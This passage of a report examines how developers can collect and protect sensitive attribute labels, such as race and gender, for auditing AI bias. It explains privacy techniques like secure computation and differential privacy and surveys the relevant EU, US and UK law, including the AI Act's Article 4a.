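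Wrong guesses also do harm, because a guess stored in a database can look like a fact. An official who sees "male" beside a name may not know that the model misclassifies half of women as men. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that six leading models misjudged an author's age, with poorly calibrated confidence. The test used writing chosen to defy the usual link between age and formal style, so it is weak evidence of the typical error rate. But people who don't fit a stereotype are also the most likely to have a false record.

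The argument is therefore weak for self-reported labels attached to names, especially for race and income, which models seem to infer poorly. These labels also expose people whose attributes a model would miss, such as the women who asked technical questions in Zaman and Garimella's study. The argument is stronger for labels of perceived gender in public photographs, because anyone can produce similar labels with a classifier.

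### Controlling who holds the labels

The simplest safeguard is gated release, in which researchers give the labels only to people they approve. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* restricts its race and gender labels, and its model, to approved applicants who acknowledge the ethical concerns. This slows down other researchers who want to check the results, and it lets the team decide which of them can. An acknowledgement also can't stop someone from copying the labels or using them for another purpose. The team has published its code, so a well-funded group could rebuild similar labels without asking.

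An independent organisation could instead hold the labels. The company sends it the model's decisions, and the organisation compares them by group and returns only the totals. Andrus and Villeneuve report that Meta and Airbnb have begun to explore such arrangements. Someone has to pay the organisation, and users have to trust it as well as the company. It also becomes a single target for hackers and court orders. The choice of custodian matters, since Penn contested a demand for names but Medicaid officials improperly gave data away.

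If the developer deletes the labels after use, thieves cannot steal them later and governments cannot seize them. But nobody can then recheck the audit, correct a labelling error or find out whether the bias has returned without collecting the labels again. Every copy also has to be deleted, which is difficult once organisations have shared the data. A classifier trained on the labels will still work after they are deleted, so the developer may need to delete that too.

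### Computing on encrypted labels

Secure multiparty computation lets several organisations calculate a total without any of them seeing the individual answers. Suppose three people record whether they belong to a minority as 1, 0 and 1. Each person splits their number into two digits whose sum ends in that number, such as 7 and 4, 3 and 7, and 9 and 2. One server receives 7, 3 and 9, and another receives 4, 7 and 2. If people choose their digits at random, neither server's digits reveal anything about anyone's answer. The servers' sums, 19 and 13, add up to 32, and the last digit is the number of minority members, 2. Real systems use much larger numbers.

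The organisations running the servers could recover every answer by combining their lists, so the method protects privacy only if at least one of them refuses to do so. It also works better for simple totals than for correcting a dataset. A developer who can't see individual labels can't notice that a classifier has labelled a man as a woman because he has long hair. An exact total can also reveal someone's answer. If the total rises from 2 to 3 after one person joins, anyone who sees both totals knows what that person answered.

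### Adding noise

Differential privacy addresses that problem by adding random noise to each published result. It requires that

P(result with a person's data) ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × P(result without it)

for every person and every possible result. The privacy parameter ε controls the strength of the guarantee. At ε = 0.1, *e*<sup>ε</sup> is about 1.105, so including someone's data can make any result at most 10.5% more likely. An outsider who sees the result therefore learns very little about whether that person was in the group.

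For a count, the standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 / ε, or about 14 people at ε = 0.1. This doesn't depend on the size of the group, so counts of small groups lose the most relative accuracy.

| Size of group | Noise as a share of the group |
|---|---|
| 50 | 28% |
| 500 | 2.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.28% |
| 50,000 | 0.03% |

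Suppose a bank approved loans for 25 of the 50 applicants from a small minority. Noise of one standard deviation would change the measured approval rate from 50% to 22% or 78%, so an audit could report severe discrimination or generous treatment when neither existed. The same noise would barely change the rate for a group of 50,000. Evidence of bias is therefore least reliable for small groups, whose members often have the most to fear from exposure.

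A larger ε reduces the noise but weakens the guarantee. At ε = 1, the standard deviation of the noise for the group of 50 falls to 1.4 people, but one person's data can make a result up to 2.7 times as likely. Repeated audits also weaken the guarantee. To publish ten counts of the same people while keeping the total ε at 0.1, the bank would have to use 0.01 for each, which would raise the standard deviation to 141, nearly three times the size of the group.

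Differential privacy protects individuals, but it doesn't hide where a group lives. Noise of 14 people would have obscured the number of Japanese Americans on a city block where 20 lived, but would hardly have changed the count for a neighbourhood where 5,000 lived.

### Who bears the risk and who has control

Andrus and Villeneuve argue that encryption and noise protect people from identification but don't give them control over what data exists or how others use it. The people in the data bear the risk of exposure, while the company that holds the data decides which differences count as unfair. The company can also adjust its system until the chosen measure looks good without treating anyone better. Consent offers limited protection when people need the service and can't realistically refuse.

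They add that marginalised groups already face more surveillance than others, often in the name of better services, and so have reason to distrust new requests for data. When users of the dating app Grindr learned that it had shared their HIV status with analytics companies, far fewer of them disclosed it. Data collected after such an incident may leave out the people who most need protection from bias.

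Andrus and Villeneuve's preferred remedy is to let the people in the data govern it. In a data cooperative, members pool their data and decide together how others may use it. In a data trust, an independent trustee decides on their behalf. They acknowledge that poorer people might join mainly for payment, and that data about members can help someone track non-members who resemble them. They also doubt that companies will cooperate without outside pressure.

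Not collecting protected attributes can also do harm. Andrus and Villeneuve give the example of the early COVID-19 pandemic, when many American states and cities failed to record patients' race, which hid how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino people were. They therefore don't oppose all collection, but want the people affected to help decide whether it is worth the risk. They also point out that interviews and small studies can sometimes reveal unfair treatment without a large database.

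Their criticism applies most strongly to self-reported records about identifiable people, and much less to some of the labels used to correct generative models. Labeling the faces in generated pictures exposes no real person. *EquiSteer* found its directions for gender and race using pairs of written prompts that described nobody in particular. Where such labels are enough, a developer can measure or reduce bias without collecting records about real people that someone could steal or subpoena.

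## When does the law allow sensitive data to be used against bias?

Equality law often calls for evidence that requires attribute labels, while data protection law restricts collecting them. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 forbids indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral rule puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without good reason, and applicants can use statistics to show it. US agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that divides the lower selection rate by the higher one and treats a result below 0.8 as a warning sign. If an employer's software selects 40 of every 100 majority applicants for interview but only 24 of every 100 from an ethnic minority, the result is 24 / 40 = 0.6. The employer can calculate this only if it has recorded or estimated applicants' ethnicity.

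European law mainly restricts collecting the labels. American law has fewer general limits on collection, but it restricts how a company may use the labels.

### What the GDPR counts as sensitive

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 9 forbids processing special category data unless an exception applies. *Article 4a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the categories as race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, health, genetics, sex life, sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone. Disability usually counts as health data.

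Article 9 of the GDPR does not list gender, age, income or location as sensitive data. They are still personal data when they concern an identifiable person, so a developer needs a legal basis for using them, but not one of the Article 9 exceptions. Checking a dataset for gender bias is therefore legally easier in Europe than checking it for racial bias.

Proxies for sensitive data can themselves count as sensitive. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about a Lithuanian law that required officials to publish their partners' names, that a partner's name can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation and so falls under Article 9. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that Article 9's prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. A postcode is not sensitive by itself, but a company that combines it with a surname to estimate ethnicity is probably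 processing special category data, even when the estimate is wrong.

Explicit consent is one exception. Sony relied on consent for FHIBE, but nobody could ask everyone shown in hundreds of millions of web images. Other exceptions cover research and matters of "substantial public interest", but both apply only if EU or national law provides for the use.

### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

The EU's AI Act of 2024 allowed some developers to use sensitive data against bias. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include those used to choose job applicants, students or borrowers. Article 10(2) requires providers, the organisations that develop these systems, to look for harmful biases in their data and correct them. Article 10(5) allowed providers to use special category data when this was strictly necessary for that work. It did not cover deployers, the organisations that use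 a system someone else developed, or a typical chatbot or image generator.

Article 10(5) never took effect. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced it with Article 4a on 27 July. The final wording differs from the European Commission's November 2025 proposal, so descriptions of the proposal may not accurately describe the law.

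| | Article 10(5), 2024 | Proposal, 2025 | Article 4a, in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers of high-risk systems | If strictly necessary | If necessary | If strictly necessary |
| Deployers of high-risk systems | Not covered | If necessary and proportionate | If strictly necessary |
| Providers and deployers of other systems and models | Not covered | If necessary and proportionate | If strictly necessary |

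The phrase "other AI systems and models" in Article 4a is broad enough to include general-purpose models such as GPT-6, although they are not named, so developers of language models and image generators can rely on the article. In every case, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". That last phrase would fit an image generator whose pictures end up on the web and then in the training data of its successors.

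The permission came well before the duty it was designed to support. Providers must start checking high-risk systems for bias on 2 December 2027 in areas such as hiring and lending, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. According to the regulation's preamble, providers need the data earlier to prepare. For other systems and models, Article 4a expressly creates no duty to look for bias.

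### The conditions

Anyone relying on Article 4a has to meet six conditions as well as the GDPR's own rules.

Developers may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data (records of invented people) and anonymised data, cannot be used to find and reduce bias effectively. This condition is hard to meet for generative models because some methods, such as the one in *EquiSteer*, already work without data about real people. A developer who wants to use real people's ethnicity would have to explain why such a method is not good enough.

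The developer must also set technical limits on reusing the data and apply state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which usually means replacing names with codes. Pseudonymisation protects people much less in photographs than in tables, since a face can identify someone without a name. The developer must keep strict, documented controls on who has access.

No other party may receive or access the data. This protects people from leaks, but it also seems to rule out some safeguards that researchers recommend, such as having an independent organisation hold the labels. The gated release of the LAION-400M labels would not meet this condition either, because approved applicants receive a copy. It is unclear from the text whether a cloud company or a firm that supplies annotators counts as another party.

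The developer must delete the data once the bias has been corrected or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. With a generative model, it is hard to know whether the bias has been corrected, because a correction may work less well on reworded prompts, as happened with Shen and colleagues' correction.

Finally, the developer must record why the data was strictly necessary and why other data would not have worked. A regulator can check this reasoning afterwards, but Article 4a does not require anyone to approve it in advance.

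### What the data protection authorities wanted

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, examined the proposal in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They supported a wider permission in principle. They reasoned that using sensitive data creates risks for the people it describes, but that undetected bias may harm more people once a system is on the market. They also accepted that no list of high-risk systems can include every system that might cause serious harm.

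Their main objections concerned the limits. They asked the legislators to restore the test of strict necessity, and the final text restores it for everyone. They asked for examples of lower-risk systems that would justify using sensitive data, and the preamble now cites software that scores applications for public permits or licences. They also pointed out that the proposal left unclear whether it gave companies a permission or a duty, and the final text settles this.

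The EDPB and EDPS recommended limiting the permission for lower-risk systems to cases where the possible harm was "sufficiently serious". The final text lists kinds of harm but sets no threshold of seriousness. A slight effect on a fundamental right might therefore qualify, although the strict necessity requirement and the GDPR's general requirement of proportionality should exclude trivial cases.

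According to *A view from Brussels*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the European Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together, with concrete examples and a discussion of bias detection. IAPP reported that they could adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

### Objections from disability and digital rights groups

The European Disability Forum (EDF) agrees that developers must find and correct bias against disabled people. In *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal and its proposed changes* (2026), it objects that the law lets them do so without asking for consent. Its examples are close to generative AI. Data for a sign-language system can include a person's face, movements and signing style, and speech recognition data can include the voices of people with unusual speech. EDF fears that companies will take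 this data from disabled people without payment and then own the product.

EDF also points out that companies will often decide for themselves when sensitive data is needed and how much to use. More than 80 children's rights, family and mental health organisations and experts asked the legislators to exclude children's data explicitly, but Article 4a contains no such exclusion.

Digital rights groups make a similar case. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position with Amnesty International, Access Now and others, argues that regulators will find it harder to notice when developers of systems outside the high-risk category misuse sensitive data, because those systems are exempt from most of the AI Act's requirements. EDRi also doubts that pseudonymisation protects people well enough now that AI tools can re-identify them. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* goes further and says the wider permission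 violates the principles of data minimisation, necessity and proportionality.

ECNL's argument is hard to reconcile with the final wording, which requires strict necessity of everyone. The point about oversight is stronger. Data protection authorities can still investigate under the GDPR, but they first have to learn that a company holds the data. The final law also requires equality bodies, which specialise in discrimination, to go through product-safety authorities when requesting documents about a high-risk system under the AI Act. EDF argues that this moves the experts further from enforcement, although the product-safety authorities must respond without undue delay.

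The critics are less clear about how to find bias without such data. EDF notes that synthetic data can reproduce the gaps and biases of the data it imitates, which is an argument for sometimes using real data. Consent would give people control, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse. A stricter Article 4a that required outside approval before large-scale collection would address more of EDF's concerns than going back to allowing such data only for high-risk systems.

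EDRi also warns about a separate proposal, the Data Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR. It could allow some sensitive data to stay in AI datasets when removing it is impossible or disproportionately difficult. This matters for web-scale training data, which contains many statements about people's religion, health and ethnicity that developers didn't collect on purpose.

### The unfinished standard on bias

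The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to deal with bias but does not specify how to measure it or how much is acceptable. Technical standards are supposed to supply that detail. The standard on bias, prEN 18283, was still a draft in November 2026, the date of its English version according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body.

Its scope covers bias in data and bias from design choices, such as the choice of algorithm. It includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification" of the system. A company's own specification may therefore help determine what counts as bias, which leaves much of the dispute over target distributions unresolved.

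The European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, have tried to speed up their work on AI. If national members support a draft during the public enquiry, the organisations can publish it without a final vote and address comments from the enquiry in the next version (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). If the bias standard takes this route, providers could have it sooner, but its first version might contain problems that reviewers had already found.

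### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, as when an employer rejects a candidate for being Black. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that disproportionately harms a group without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a company required diplomas and test scores for jobs in which neither had been shown to predict performance. In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination.

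These two rules can conflict. To avoid disparate impact, a developer may need to find out how a model affects each race and then change the model. But changing it because of race might itself be disparate treatment.

| Use of race labels | Is it disparate treatment? |
|---|---|
| Comparing a model's decisions by group | Unlikely, since nobody is treated differently |
| Reweighting data or editing a model before anyone uses it | Disputed |
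| Applying different pass marks to different races | Almost certainly |

In 1991, Congress banned employers from setting different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests. Kleinberg and colleagues suggested separate thresholds for college admissions, but thresholds that differ by race would also be hard to defend legally there, since the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in 2023.

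The dispute over training depends partly on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven gave firefighters promotion exams, then discarded the results because almost no minority candidates would have been promoted. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the court accepted that an employer may consider race when designing a test, before anyone takes it, to give everyone a fair opportunity.

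Training a model resembles designing a test. The law review article *Race-Aware Algorithms* argues that many race-aware steps in building a model merely remove unfairness, and that nobody is entitled to a biased model's results. The opposing argument is that a developer who picks, from several models, the one with the best racial balance has chosen because of race. Another model might have accepted someone whom the chosen model rejects. No American court appears to have decided whether race-aware training of a generative model is disparate treatment.

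Karvonen and Marks used race labels to make a model respond the same way whatever race an applicant's name suggested. This should be easier to defend legally than reweighting data towards a chosen racial balance, because the goal is to keep race from affecting any individual decision.

Most generated pictures and stories fall outside these laws because they don't decide who gets a job or a loan. Housing adverts are an exception, because federal law forbids them from indicating a racial preference. In *Ragin v. New York Times* (1991), an appeals court let a case proceed over housing adverts that rarely showed Black models. A company that uses generated pictures in its housing adverts might face the same claim.

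### Race in lending records

Limits on collecting sensitive data can be inconsistent, as they are in lending. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders from asking applicants about their race, religion, national origin or sex. For most home loans, however, federal rules require lenders to request and report race, ethnicity and sex so that regulators can look for discrimination. If someone applying in person declines to answer, the lender must record a guess based on appearance or surname. Regulation B also lets lenders collect such information for a "self-test" of their own compliance.

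For car loans and credit cards, lenders and regulators have therefore often relied on estimates such as BISG. People can still measure racial gaps under the ban on asking, but with perceived or estimated labels instead of self-reported ones. As the study of North Carolina insurance prices found, such labels can exaggerate a gap as well as hide one.

### The federal orders of 2025

In April 2025, President Trump signed *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, an executive order meant to end disparate-impact liability as far as possible. It directs federal agencies to give such cases low priority. The EEOC then moved to close its pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September 2025. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B, and in December the Justice Department deleted it from its rules for organisations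 that receive federal money.

Trump does not appear to have revoked the order by late 2026, but an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Workers can still bring their own disparate-impact claims under Title VII, and states can enforce their own laws. California's rules on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, make a company's testing for bias relevant to its defence, which gives companies operating there a reason to measure bias that federal agencies no longer provide. The order does not forbid measuring bias, but a company may worry that a record of racial gaps will be used against it while federal enforcers focus on disparate treatment.

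A second order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, issued in July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. One of the failures it describes is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures, as Gemini had done. Developers must not deliberately build ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these requirements into their contracts.

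This order also seems to remain in force, but it covers only what the government buys. It defines language models as models that can produce natural-language answers, so it may not cover a simple image generator, though it would cover a chatbot that also generates images. Measuring bias by group does not conflict with the order. A hidden target of equal shares for each group might, and a developer who published the default target would have a better defence.

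### The United Kingdom

Since 2018, UK law has had a broader permission that isn't limited to AI and doesn't depend on a system's risk level. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, including the Article 9 categories. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations process data on ethnic origin, religious or philosophical belief, health and sexual orientation when this is necessary to review whether groups receive equal opportunity or treatment.

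Under this permission, the organisation can't use the data to make decisions about particular individuals, must avoid causing substantial damage or distress, and must stop using a person's data if they object in writing. It also needs a policy document explaining how it will comply and when it will delete the data. The permission clearly covers an audit. It less clearly covers correction, because it refers to reviewing equality "with a view to enabling" its promotion, although an audit that could never lead to a correction would have little purpose.

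### Labelling a web image set

Suppose a company in the EU sells an image generator and wants to know whether its training images under-represent some ethnic groups. It plans to use a classifier to label the perceived ethnicity of each person in the images, as Girrbach's team did for LAION-400M.

A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data even without a name. It isn't automatically special category data, but a label for perceived ethnicity probably is. The Court of Justice's reasoning about incorrect information makes it risky to argue that such a label is exempt because it is only a guess. Labels for perceived gender would need only an ordinary legal basis.

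The AI Act may also prohibit the classifier itself. Since February 2025, it has banned systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race. The ban exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as images, so this audit should be allowed if the company obtained the pictures lawfully. Whether pictures copied from the web without permission meet that condition is open to dispute.

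The company could then rely on Article 4a, because its generator is one of the "other AI systems and models". It would have to show that the bias is likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. This would be fairly easy if customers use the generator for job or housing adverts, and harder if they mostly use it for fantasy art.

Strict necessity is the biggest obstacle to labelling everyone. If the company only wants to know which groups its generator draws, it can label generated pictures, which normally show no real person. To find out whether the training data is the cause, it could start with a sample. The margin of error for a group's share, at 95% confidence, is about

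1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

where *p* is the share and *n* the number of people with a clear label. For a margin of one percentage point, even in the worst case of *p* = 0.5, the company needs 9,604 people. In LAION-400M, more than half of the boxes had no clear race label, so it would have to examine over 19,000. Girrbach's team labelled 199.9 million.

Measuring associations requires a larger sample. The company would need 97 clearly labelled people per word, or about 360,000 in total, to estimate a group's share to within 10 percentage points for each of the team's 3,710 words for people. That total is still less than 0.2% of the boxes. These figures don't account for classifier errors, which a larger sample would not fix.

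A company has a better reason to label every picture if it plans to reweight the data. But Choi and colleagues calculated weights using only a small, balanced reference dataset, so a regulator could ask why the company did not try that first. The company must not share any labels it makes, and must delete them afterwards.

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, according to the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A university team covered by this exemption would be free of the Act's duties, but it probably couldn't use Article 4a either. It would need consent or a research exception in EU or national law, and national laws differ.

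A British company could rely on the equality-review condition if the labelling was necessary and the company never used the labels to make decisions about the people pictured. Hardly anyone would exercise their right to object, because most people wouldn't know that their photograph was in the collection.

In the United States, no general federal law prohibits companies from labeling perceived race in public photographs, but state privacy laws can apply. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects a scan of someone's facial geometry. In 2019, IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of about a million Flickr photographs annotated with facial measurements to help make face recognition fairer. Illinois residents sued IBM, and in 2020 a federal judge allowed much of the case to proceed.
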